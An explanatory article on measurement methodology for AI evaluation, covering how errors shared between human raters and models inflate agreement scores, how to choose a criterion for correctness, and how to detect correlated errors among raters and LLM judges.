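# Choosing a reference standard for evaluating AI judgements when raters and models share the same systematic errors

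## What a reference standard is and how shared errors distort a score

Developers and researchers usually evaluate an AI system's judgements by comparing them with human judgements. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand cases, pay people, called *raters*, to label each one (true or false, safe or unsafe, polite or abusive), then run the system on the same cases. The raters' labels, combined into one answer per case, form the *reference standard*. The system's *agreement score* is the share of cases on which it matches that standard. This score often appears in published tables as "accuracy".

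*True accuracy* is the share of cases on which the system gives the correct judgement, whether or not anyone can observe it. The *criterion* is what a judgement has to get right to count as correct, and a reference standard is only a means of measuring it. Raters make mistakes, so the agreement score usually differs somewhat from true accuracy. The size and direction of the difference depend largely on whether the system makes the same mistakes as the raters.

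### An invented case

Suppose raters sort 1,000 answers into true and false, and get 800 right. The other 200 are false but confidently worded, and the raters labelled them all true. Model A gives the same label as the raters on all 1,000 answers, including those 200. Model B labels all 1,000 correctly.

| | 800 ordinary answers | 200 confident falsehoods | Agreement score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
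| Raters | right | wrong | – | 80% |
| Model A | right | wrong | 100% | 80% |
| Model B | right | right | 80% | 100% |

An evaluator who sees only the scores will pick Model A with some confidence, since no model can score above 100%. Even a partial improvement in accuracy can lower the score. If Model A's developer retrains it to reject 50 of the 200 falsehoods, its true accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but its score falls from 100% to 95%.

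People who evaluate medical tests have the same problem, and their regulators have written guidance on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition". Anything less is a "non-reference standard". A manufacturer who compares a new test with a non-reference standard should report only "percent agreement", not sensitivity or specificity (the shares of people with and without the condition whom the test classifies correctly), because two tests can agree and both be wrong. The FDA also describes Model B's predicament. If the new test is better than its comparator, agreement will be poor. Agreement can be just as poor when the comparator is fairly accurate and the new test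 is bad, and no statistical method can distinguish these cases from the comparison alone. AI evaluators use "reference standard" more loosely, for whatever labels they score a system against, and this looser sense is convenient when the quality of the labels is itself in doubt.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, chest CT scans were in a position similar to Model B's. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study by Ai and colleagues that checked the scans against a single PCR test per patient. The scans' measured sensitivity was 97%, but their measured specificity was only 25%. PCR misses some early infections, and the study counted every infected patient whom the scan caught and the PCR test missed as a false alarm. Ai and colleagues acknowledged that they may have underestimated the specificity for this reason.

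### Why scatter is visible and a common bias is not

Raters make two kinds of error. A *random error* is a slip, such as misreading a sentence, pressing the wrong key, or deciding the same case differently from one week to the next. A *systematic error*, or bias, recurs in the same direction on a recognisable kind of case, as with the confident falsehoods. Repetition eventually balances out random error, as Pavlou and colleagues explain, but not bias. Statisticians commonly write each label as the true label plus an error term. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) observes that much of the machine-learning literature treats that error as homogeneous or purely random, although decades of research in other fields suggest that it often has a structure.

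One reason bias is neglected may be that it is hard to see. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates this with a shooting arcade where four teams of five people compete, each person firing one shot. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B's shots also cluster, but away from it, perhaps because the team's shared rifle has a bent sight. Team C's shots scatter around the bull's-eye, and Team D's scatter around some other point. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, anyone can still see that C's and D's shots are scattered, but nobody can tell A from B.

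Kahneman and colleagues consider it convenient that scatter can be measured even when the true answer is unknown or unknowable. An evaluator worried about bias sees a drawback, because a table of rater labels alone can show how much raters disagree but not whether they share an error.

*Reliability* is whether the same raters, or others like them, would give the same labels again. *Validity* is whether the labels measure the criterion. The usual statistics of agreement among raters, such as Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for what chance alone would produce) and the intraclass correlation, measure reliability. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two *LLM judges*, language models that grade the outputs of other systems, with nine human annotators on 300 responses. The annotators had an intraclass correlation of 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the study concluded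 that variability among them is unlikely to explain any substantial disagreement between humans and models. That conclusion is sound, but a bias shared by all nine annotators would not change the 0.996. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) notes that agreement among its panel of four LLM judges "establishes reliability, not validity", since all four could be wrong relative to a human. Human annotators can likewise agree with one another and all be wrong relative to the truth.

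Extra raters help little, as a variation on the invented case shows. Suppose the raters also make random errors, so that each errs with probability 0.1 on an ordinary answer and 0.9 on a confident falsehood. A single rater will then make about 80 + 180 = 260 errors. Now suppose the majority decides among five raters whose random errors are independent. The majority errs on less than 1% of ordinary answers, or about 7 of the 800, and on more than 99% of confident falsehoods, or about 198 of the 200. The total falls to about 205. Adding more raters brings it closer to 200 but never below.

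Agreement among the raters does not reveal this shared error. Two raters reach the same verdict on 82% of the ordinary answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on 82% of the confident falsehoods (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

### The agreement formula

For yes-or-no judgements it is possible to work out exactly what shared errors add to a score. Let *m* be the share of cases on which the model is wrong, *r* the share on which the reference standard is wrong, and *q* the share on which both are wrong. There are only two possible answers, so when both are wrong they have given the same wrong answer, and the evaluator counts a match. The other matches are the cases on which both are right. To find their share, start from 1, subtract the model's errors and the reference's errors, and add back the cases that this subtracts twice:

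both right = 1 − m − r + q

Adding the cases on which both are wrong gives the score:

agreement = 1 − m − r + 2q

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong together on a share *mr* of the cases. The covariance of the errors, *c*, is the amount by which the real overlap exceeds that, so q = mr + c. Putting this in and rearranging,

agreement = (1 − m)(1 − r) + mr + 2c

The terms without *c* give the agreement that two independent judges would reach. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same expression, written with accuracies instead of error rates, as its baseline for comparing the errors of human and machine vision. It needs this baseline because two accurate observers will agree on many trials by chance alone. The last term, 2c, is the agreement that shared errors add.

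If a model and a reference standard are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, their agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. If they are wrong on exactly the same cases, the share both get wrong (q) is 0.2, which is 0.16 (c) more than under independence, and agreement is 0.68 + 2 × 0.16, or 100%. If their errors never coincide, agreement falls to 60%. The model's true accuracy is 80% in all three scenarios.

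The version of the formula that includes *q* gives two thresholds. A model scores above its true accuracy, 1 − *m*, when *q* is greater than *r*/2, meaning that it repeats more than half of the reference's errors. A model whose errors are independent of the reference's repeats only a fraction *m* of the reference's errors, so it scores below its true accuracy if it is right more than half the time. This is why evaluators who think of label errors as random expect them to make scores too low. The second threshold concerns rankings. A flawed model outscores a perfect one, which scores 1 − *r*, when *q* is greater than *m*/2, meaning that the flawed model shares more than half of its own errors with the reference. Model A is well above this threshold because it shares all of its errors.

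The figure 1 − r is worth knowing for any dataset, because a score above it requires shared errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that its labels are about 97.1% accurate, based on 197 clips checked by one listener. It notes that a score much above this would mean agreeing with labeller error. A score below 1 − r, such as the 86.13% of its best model, does not rule out shared errors.

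When statisticians call judges' errors independent, they usually mean *conditionally independent*, which means that, given the truth of a case, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Two judges can meet this condition and still have a positive *c* over the whole dataset if, for example, both err more often on false answers than on true ones. Their errors then tend to fall on the same cases, even though the errors are unrelated among the true answers and among the false ones.

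Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, derive a version of the formula for any number of classes. They write R for a model's agreement with the reference and T for its agreement with the truth, and show that

R = aT + b + J

where *a* and *b* depend only on the raters' error rate and the number of classes, and J, their "co-labeling covariance", collects the agreement beyond what conditionally independent errors would produce. With two classes, a is 1 − 2r, b is r, and J is 2c. Their derivation assumes that raters err equally often whatever the true class and that every wrong class is equally likely. The formula for yes-or-no judgements needs no such assumption.

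Cheng and colleagues apply the result to a practical question: when one model or prompt has a higher R than another against the same raters, does it also have a higher T? The difference in R equals *a* times the difference in T, plus the change in J. They argue that a better model will probably share fewer errors with the raters, so J will fall and the observed gain will, if anything, understate the real one. But a large enough fall in J can make a real improvement look like a loss. In the invented case, going from Model A to Model B raises T by 0.2, which by itself would raise R by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, but J falls from 0.32 to zero, so R falls by 0.20. An evaluator who discards whatever lowers R would therefore reject the better model. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, raise the same concern about medical tests,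 where an imperfect reference may bias the comparison between two tests as well as the estimate for each.

### One classifier, two faulty references

Errors in the reference standard can distort other common measures more than they distort overall agreement. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier of known quality and scored it against reference standards of known quality. His worked example has 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive. The classifier is right on 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives, so its true *recall* (the share of positives that it finds, which doctors call sensitivity) is 0.8. The reference standard is more accurate than the classifier and is right on 90% of each class.

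A 10% error rate has a large effect here because positives are rare. The reference misses 10 of the 100 true positives and wrongly labels 90 of the 900 negatives as positive, so half of its 180 positive labels are wrong. If the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's, it flags 72 of the 90 items with correct positive labels and 18 of the 90 with incorrect ones. That makes 90 out of 180, so its recall appears to be 0.50.

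In Foody's other version, the errors are as strongly correlated as possible, so the classifier gets every case wrong that the reference gets wrong. The 90 cases that the reference wrongly labels positive therefore count as successes, along with the 80 true positives that the classifier found. The classifier matches 170 of the reference's 180 positives, which gives it an apparent recall of 0.94.

| | Perfect reference | 10% error, independent | 10% error, all shared |
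|---|---|---|---|
| Positives matched | 80 of 100 | 90 of 180 | 170 of 180 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Overall agreement | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The classifier is the same in every column. The agreement formula gives the bottom row, with m = 0.2, r = 0.1 (0 in the first column) and q equal to 0, 0.02 and 0.1. Precision, the share of the classifier's positive calls that are correct, is a partial exception to the pattern. It rises a little even when the errors are independent, because the reference standard wrongly labels some negatives as positive, and a false alarm on one of those cases counts as correct. Foody found that independent errors can raise or lower precision, depending on how common positives are, while shared errors raised every accuracy measure he tried.

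Even a moderate correlation between errors can cause much of the distortion that complete overlap does. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test detects only half of all infections and never gives a false positive, while the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is also 80%, but if the two tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%. This happens because the new test is more likely to detect the infections that the reference detects, and the infections that both tests miss are left out of the calculation.

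Foody also tested a classifier that is right only half the time on either class, against a reference with a 30% error rate. The classifier again shared all of the reference's errors. Its apparent Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a coin toss, reached 0.65. By the agreement formula, this classifier would score 80% (1 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.6). A coin toss would score only 50% against any reference, because its errors are independent of the reference's. A classifier that scores 80% with a true accuracy of 50% must be picking up something real in the cases, namely the raters' mistakes.

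These are all simulations in which researchers chose the amount of overlap. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, showed the effect with human mistakes and a trained model. They used 1,827 tweets in which experts had marked the part of speech of every word and which crowd workers had later relabelled. They replaced between 0% and 20% of the expert labels with wrong ones and trained a language model on them. They then tested the model both on labels with the same kind of errors and on the clean expert labels. When the errors were random, performance on the clean labels stayed high even with a lot of noise. When the errors came from human annotators who had disagreed with the experts, the model's score on the labels with errors appeared to rise as errors were added, while its score on the clean labels fell steadily. Chong and colleagues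 explain the difference by noting that human errors correlate with the text, so a model can learn them. The expert labels will contain some errors of their own, and the model was small by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how large its effect is today.

In practice, nobody has the clean labels, so nobody knows *q* or *c*. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, checked its LLM judge against six human annotators. The judge agreed with them on 86.7% of 180 comparisons, close to the 88.9% that the annotators reached among themselves. Two judges would agree 86.7% of the time if each were about 93% accurate and their errors were independent, but also if each were 70% accurate and both were wrong on the same cases about 23% of the time. The EUDAIMONIA judge may well be a good one, but we can't tell from the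 agreement rate alone.

Methods for correcting such figures exist, but the simple ones have to assume that the judge and the human raters don't share errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover an LLM judge's real error rates from imperfect human labels, provided that the evaluator knows how often the humans err and that the judge's and humans' errors are conditionally independent. There is reason to doubt that judges' errors are independent in general. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two LLM judges shared about two-thirds of their errors with each other, counted against human verdicts. It is harder to establish whether models share errors with the human raters, because human verdicts can't then be used to identify the errors.

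## Deciding what a correct judgement would be

In the invented case of the confident falsehoods, Model B was better because the evaluator cared whether the answers were true. An evaluator who wanted to predict what the raters would say should have preferred Model A, and its 100% score would have been correct. The evaluator has to write down the criterion before collecting labels, because it determines whether a bias that all the raters share is an error.

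### Six candidate criteria

Suppose a lender wants to evaluate a model on loan applications, and its loan officers all overrate applicants who write fluently. The lender could mean at least six things by "a correct judgement".

A correct judgement could mean the one a typical loan officer would make. The model then has to predict the effect of the officers' preference for fluent writing, and a model without that preference will make mistakes. A high score justifies using the model in place of the lender's officers, with the same faults they have. The labels can still be wrong, but only if they misrepresent the officers' judgements, for instance because the lender asked none of its junior staff.

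The lender could instead care about a present fact, such as whether the applicant earns the income stated on the form, or a later outcome, such as whether the applicant repays within five years. The officers' bias is an error on either criterion, whether or not anyone notices it. If the model scores well against payslips, it is usually right about income. A high score against repayment records shows that it can predict repayment among people like those who received loans, since rejected applicants have no repayment records.

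The reference standard could also be the verdict of an idealised judge, such as a loan officer with full information, unlimited time and no prejudices. By this standard, a preference for fluent writing is an error if an officer in that position would give it up. No such officer exists, so the lender has to estimate the verdict, and a high score is only as reliable as the method of estimating it.

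Conformity to a norm, such as a rule of logic or probability theory, is easier to check. For example, an applicant can't be more likely to default within one year than within two. If a model puts the chance at 8% within one year and 5% within two, the lender can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without waiting to see whether the applicant defaults. But officers who overrate every fluent applicant to the same degree break no such rule. A high score on this kind of check shows that a model's judgements are consistent with each other, but they may still all be wrong.

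Finally, the lender might accept a distribution of reasonable answers. If 60% of competent officers would approve an application and 40% would refuse it, the lender could require the model to reproduce that split, or only to give an answer that some competent officer would give. A bias that all the officers share shifts the whole distribution, so it counts as an error only if the lender has grounds other than the officers' answers for calling an answer unreasonable.

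| Criterion | What a high score licenses | Is a bias common to all raters an error? |
|---|---|---|
| What typical raters would say | Using the model to predict or replace those raters | No |
| A present fact | Relying on the model about that fact | Yes |
| A later outcome | Relying on its predictions in similar cases | Yes |
| The verdict of an idealised judge | Relying on the model as far as the estimate of that verdict is sound | Only if the idealised judge would not share it |
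| Conformity to a norm | Treating the judgements as consistent, though perhaps false | Only if it breaks the norm |
| A distribution of reasonable answers | Treating the answers as within, or typical of, the reasonable range | Only if something besides the raters' answers settles what is reasonable |

Suppose a lender scores a model against its officers' decisions and then advertises that the model finds people who will repay. The lender has measured agreement with its officers but made a claim about repayment.

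### Thorndike's ultimate criterion

Personnel psychologists call the difficulty of choosing and measuring a target the "criterion problem". The psychologist Robert Thorndike worked on aircrew selection for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. The programme was meant to assign men to the training that would make later operations most effective, but psychologists needed a more immediate measure of success to check their aptitude tests against. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) assesses such measures for relevance, reliability and freedom from bias.

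Two years later Thorndike called the real target the *ultimate criterion*, "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" (quoted in National Research Council, *Performance Assessment for the Workplace*, 1991). According to the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, he thought this goal "very complex and never completely accessible". Psychologists therefore work with approximations, which they usually can't check against the ultimate criterion (Gottfredson, *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, 1991).

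The two main flaws an approximation can have are *criterion deficiency*, where the measure misses part of the target, and *criterion contamination*, where it includes something else. The National Research Council gives military training grades as an example of both. The grades came largely from written tests, so they could leave out skill with equipment (deficiency) and depend more on verbal ability than the job does (contamination). Ratings of an AI system's helpfulness would be deficient if the raters never tried the advice, and contaminated if they favoured long answers.

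The thing being evaluated can also contaminate the reference standard. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), teaching material from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes a supervisor who learns that an employee did well on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more generously. The test will seem to predict good decisions partly because the supervisor saw the result. Seeing a model's answer before labelling a case may influence a rater in a similar way.

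The National Research Council explains that contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor, the test being evaluated. Shared errors are this kind of contamination, with the AI system in place of the test, and they distorted the comparison between Models A and B.

Deficiency can distort a comparison just as easily. The council reports on a hands-on test for US Marine riflemen in which live firing made up a quarter of the total score. General aptitude scores correlated 0.51 with land navigation scores but only 0.13 with live firing scores. An evaluator who dropped live firing to save money would probably find that the aptitude test seemed to predict better who makes a good rifleman.

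### Whose norm? The conjunction fallacy

Norms such as the laws of probability don't depend on raters' opinions, but psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about which norms apply to which questions.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, begin by conceding that the "correct" probability of an event is hard to define. People who know different things may assign it different probabilities, and outside random sampling probability theory only constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another. One such constraint is the *conjunction rule*: the probability that A and B are both true can't exceed the probability that A is true,

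P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both hold is also a case in which A holds.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test of the rule describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Respondents are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In the version with only these two options, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, as Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people substitute resemblance for probability. They agree that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, but consider it a mistake to rank the probabilities in the same order.

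The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments like this can't show people to be irrational, because norms of reasoning get their authority from the considered intuitions of ordinary people. On his view, people may make mistakes when they apply their competence, through inattention for example, but the competence itself is sound. If most respondents give the "wrong" answer and stand by it, the experimenters may have chosen the wrong norm. An evaluator who accepted this view could not call a judgement biased if everyone still held it after reflection. Cohen had also proposed a non-standard "Baconian" theory of probability, but the conjunction rule holds there too, as Tversky and Kahneman note, so the theory doesn't justify breaking the rule in Linda's case.

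The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepted the rule but objected that the experimenters applied it as a narrow norm, without regard to content or context. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and respondents may reasonably assume that the experimenter described Linda for a purpose. Gigerenzer also doubted that probability theory applies to a single person. Far fewer people break the rule when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

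Some of these objections can be tested, including the one that respondents may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist" when the two options appear together. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, reproduces an account of a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five to rank from most to least probable. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller.

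Tversky and Kahneman also found the pattern in a question about counting. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and another how many seven-letter words have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place. Ambiguity in the word "probable" cannot explain this result. However, each participant answered only one of the questions, so no individual gave inconsistent estimates.

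Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied to the critics with data on individual differences. They reasoned that if experimenters were applying the wrong norm, more able people would have no reason to follow it more often. They found that students with higher scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, were more likely to give the standard answer to the Linda problem and to many similar ones. They took this as evidence for the norm, and accepted that the norm is more doubtful where the pattern is missing, as on some base-rate problems. The argument has some force, but it relies on agreement among able students, who may have learned the same habits as the experimenters from the same kind of schooling.

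The same dispute arises in AI evaluation. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores models for accuracy on conjunction-fallacy questions, among many others, and interprets less bias as more rationality. It also measures rationality by how often a model betrays the other player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Many thoughtful people would call cooperation reasonable in that game. A high score shows conformity to the norms that Zhou and colleagues chose, and a reader who rejects one of those norms can disregard that part of the score. An evaluator can avoid much of the argument over the conjunction rule by asking about frequencies and stating that "bank tellers" include feminist ones.

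### When human-likeness is the target

Some evaluators want a model to make human mistakes. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *human-level* performance, which matches or exceeds human accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which resembles that of humans in its errors, uncertainty and spread of answers. A program that proves theorems by methods no mathematician would use may be human-level without being human-like.

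They argue that human-likeness is useful when people have to predict what an AI partner will do, or when researchers use a model to simulate human participants. They consider it necessary for subjective tasks with no normative standard of correctness, such as judging humour, social appropriateness or moral permissibility, and call scoring such tasks against one fixed label "fundamentally misguided". They say that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive in theorem proving or protein structure prediction.

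In one study of how well existing labels represent people, 117 online participants rated each answer option for items from nine benchmarks, 30 from each, on a slider from 0 to 100. On average, the participants agreed with the benchmark's label in 69.7% of trials. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions and 72% on moral permissibility, but 45% on a task about whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would produce 50%. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but the participants gave it an average of 69.4, towards the supportive end.

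These figures are a serious problem for anyone who uses the labels to measure human-likeness, but they don't show that the labels are wrong by every criterion. Two of the nine benchmarks include questions about what characters in a story believe, and the story can determine the correct answer even if many readers get it wrong.

The correct judgement also depends on the model's purpose, which the division of tasks into subjective and objective leaves out. A model that simulates survey respondents should commit the conjunction fallacy about as often as they do, while a model that advises an insurer should avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral judgement can be correct independently of what people think. An evaluator who scores moral judgements by their similarity to human ones should state that this standard does not count a prejudice shared by all the respondents as an error.

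### When a case has more than one reasonable answer

Raters usually have to pick one label per case, even when they think two would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing this choice can lead evaluators to select the wrong LLM judge. The paper uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one label is reasonable. It contrasts *forced choice*, in which the rater gives one label, with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every label that seems reasonable.

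Suppose a website has 100 comments to moderate, of which 80 are clear-cut. The raters think that each of the other 20 could reasonably count as toxic or as not toxic, and when they have to choose, they give the commenter the benefit of the doubt and answer "not toxic". Judge X also answers "not toxic", but because it rates no other answer as reasonable. Judge Y rates both answers as reasonable, as the raters do, but answers "toxic" when forced to choose. On forced choices, X agrees with the raters on all 100 comments and Y on only 80. But if the site hides any comment that at least half of the raters think could reasonably count as toxic, Y makes the decision that the raters' response sets imply on all 100 comments, and X on only 80. The ranking has reversed, as it did with Models A and B, although here no rater has made a mistake.

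Forced choices alone can't reveal this, because many patterns of response sets would produce the same forced choices. In a preprint of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the researchers took existing human ratings for properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and had each LLM rate every item ten times under both kinds of instruction. Nobody had collected response sets from the human raters, so the researchers modelled them with a parameter β, the probability that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied β over the range they had estimated for the LLMs.

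For each way of measuring agreement with humans, Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it did two practical jobs: filtering content as the human response sets would require, and estimating how many outputs have some property. The published study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. They report that judges selected by standard validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

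The harm varied by task. When the preprint's task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, a conventional agreement statistic and the practical test favoured the same judge. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the judge ranked best by one forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent outputs by 0.28 more than the best available judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLMs also differed widely in how they settled unclear cases, with estimates of β for the fluency task ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

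The models are now old and the human response sets are simulated, so the 31% doesn't indicate how large the loss would be in any particular evaluation today. The mechanism doesn't depend on either, though, and the remedies take little effort. The preprint recommends telling raters how to resolve unclear cases, for instance with a clearly defined "maybe" option, or collecting response sets. If forced-choice ratings have already been collected, a small extra sample with both kinds of rating can help. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full information.

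Response sets still come from the raters, however, so collecting them does not remove shared errors.

### Independence, accuracy and construct validity

After choosing a criterion, the evaluator must ask how well a proposed reference standard measures it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) separates three properties that are easy to confuse. The paper is about AI systems that look for apical periodontitis (inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root), usually on dental X-rays.

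*Reference independence* means that whoever determined the reference did so without access to the data the model uses. A dentist's reading of the same X-ray the model uses fails this test. Of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, 34 used a reading of the same image or a reference whose origin the reviewers could not establish. The review was not systematic, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

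*Reference accuracy* is how closely the reference approximates the target. A three-dimensional scan read by dentists who haven't seen the X-ray is independent of it, but not perfectly accurate. In human cadavers, such scans revealed 89% of the cases that examination of the tissue confirmed, while a single digital X-ray revealed 27%.

Low accuracy without independence can make a reported figure very misleading. Suppose a model finds 90% of the cases that a dentist marked on the X-ray, and flags 2% of those the dentist left unmarked. If the dentist catches only 27% of the real disease, and the model follows the dentist's labels without picking up anything else about the disease, the share of real disease that the model finds is

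0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a real model might detect some of what dentists miss, and a study that uses only the dentists' labels can't show whether it does.

A label has *construct validity* if it refers to what the developer claims the model detects. Dentists who label X-rays mark dark areas in the bone, but some of these areas do not originate in the tooth's pulp or root canal. Such cases made up 5.6% of 1,611 lesions around the roots in one series, and 42.4% of 236 surgical biopsies, a more selected group. In Thorndike's terms, the label is contaminated. A sharper image would not help, because it would only make the dentist more certain that a dark area was there.

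Whether a reference is good enough depends on what the developer claims the model can do. Labels from experts who read the same X-ray are adequate for testing a claim that a model finds the dark areas experts would mark, but not a claim that it detects the disease.

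## Testing whether raters and models share an error

An evaluator can look for shared errors in two ways. The first is to collect cases with trusted answers and count how often the raters and the model are wrong on the same ones. This can reveal any kind of shared error, provided the trusted answers are correct. The second is a *perturbation test*, in which the evaluator changes something that should not affect the judgement, such as how confidently an answer is worded, and checks whether the raters and the model both change their verdicts. This test needs no correct answers, but it reveals only the errors that the change triggers.

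### Counting mistakes in common

Suppose an evaluator establishes the truth for 200 cases. The raters' labels are wrong on 40 of them, the model is wrong on 30, and both are wrong on 20. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 6 cases (40 × 30 / 200).

The *error correlation* puts this excess on a standard scale. The evaluator writes a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer, once for the raters and once for the model, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two lists. In the notation of the agreement formula,

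φ = (q − mr) / √(m(1 − m) × r(1 − r))

φ is 0 when the errors overlap only as often as independent errors would, and 1 when they fall on exactly the same cases. Here m is 0.15, r is 0.20 and q is 0.10, so φ is 0.07 / 0.143, or about 0.49.

A correlation this high does not necessarily inflate the score. The model repeats exactly half of the raters' errors, so its score equals its true accuracy of 85%, although a perfect model would score only 80%.

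With more than two possible answers, two judges can both be wrong without agreeing, and φ treats that as overlap too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that counts different wrong answers as disagreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

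Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore count as similar, although their top answers differ. Chance agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would reach if each spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

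For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. Their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. If they agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. A positive value doesn't explain why the mistakes coincide. Two models with little else in common could both choose the same wrong option because it seems very plausible.

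Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

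Models in general often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies and with different architectures.

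Kim and colleagues then replaced the raters with an LLM judge, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for models more accurate than it. As in the invented case of Models A and B, this happens because a model gains credit for wrong answers it shares with the judge and loses credit where it is right and the judge is wrong.

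### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Evaluators often use a panel of LLM judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Error correlation limits how far this can work. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation φ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

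n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine LLMs from seven model families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 independent judges

Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1 / 0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently.

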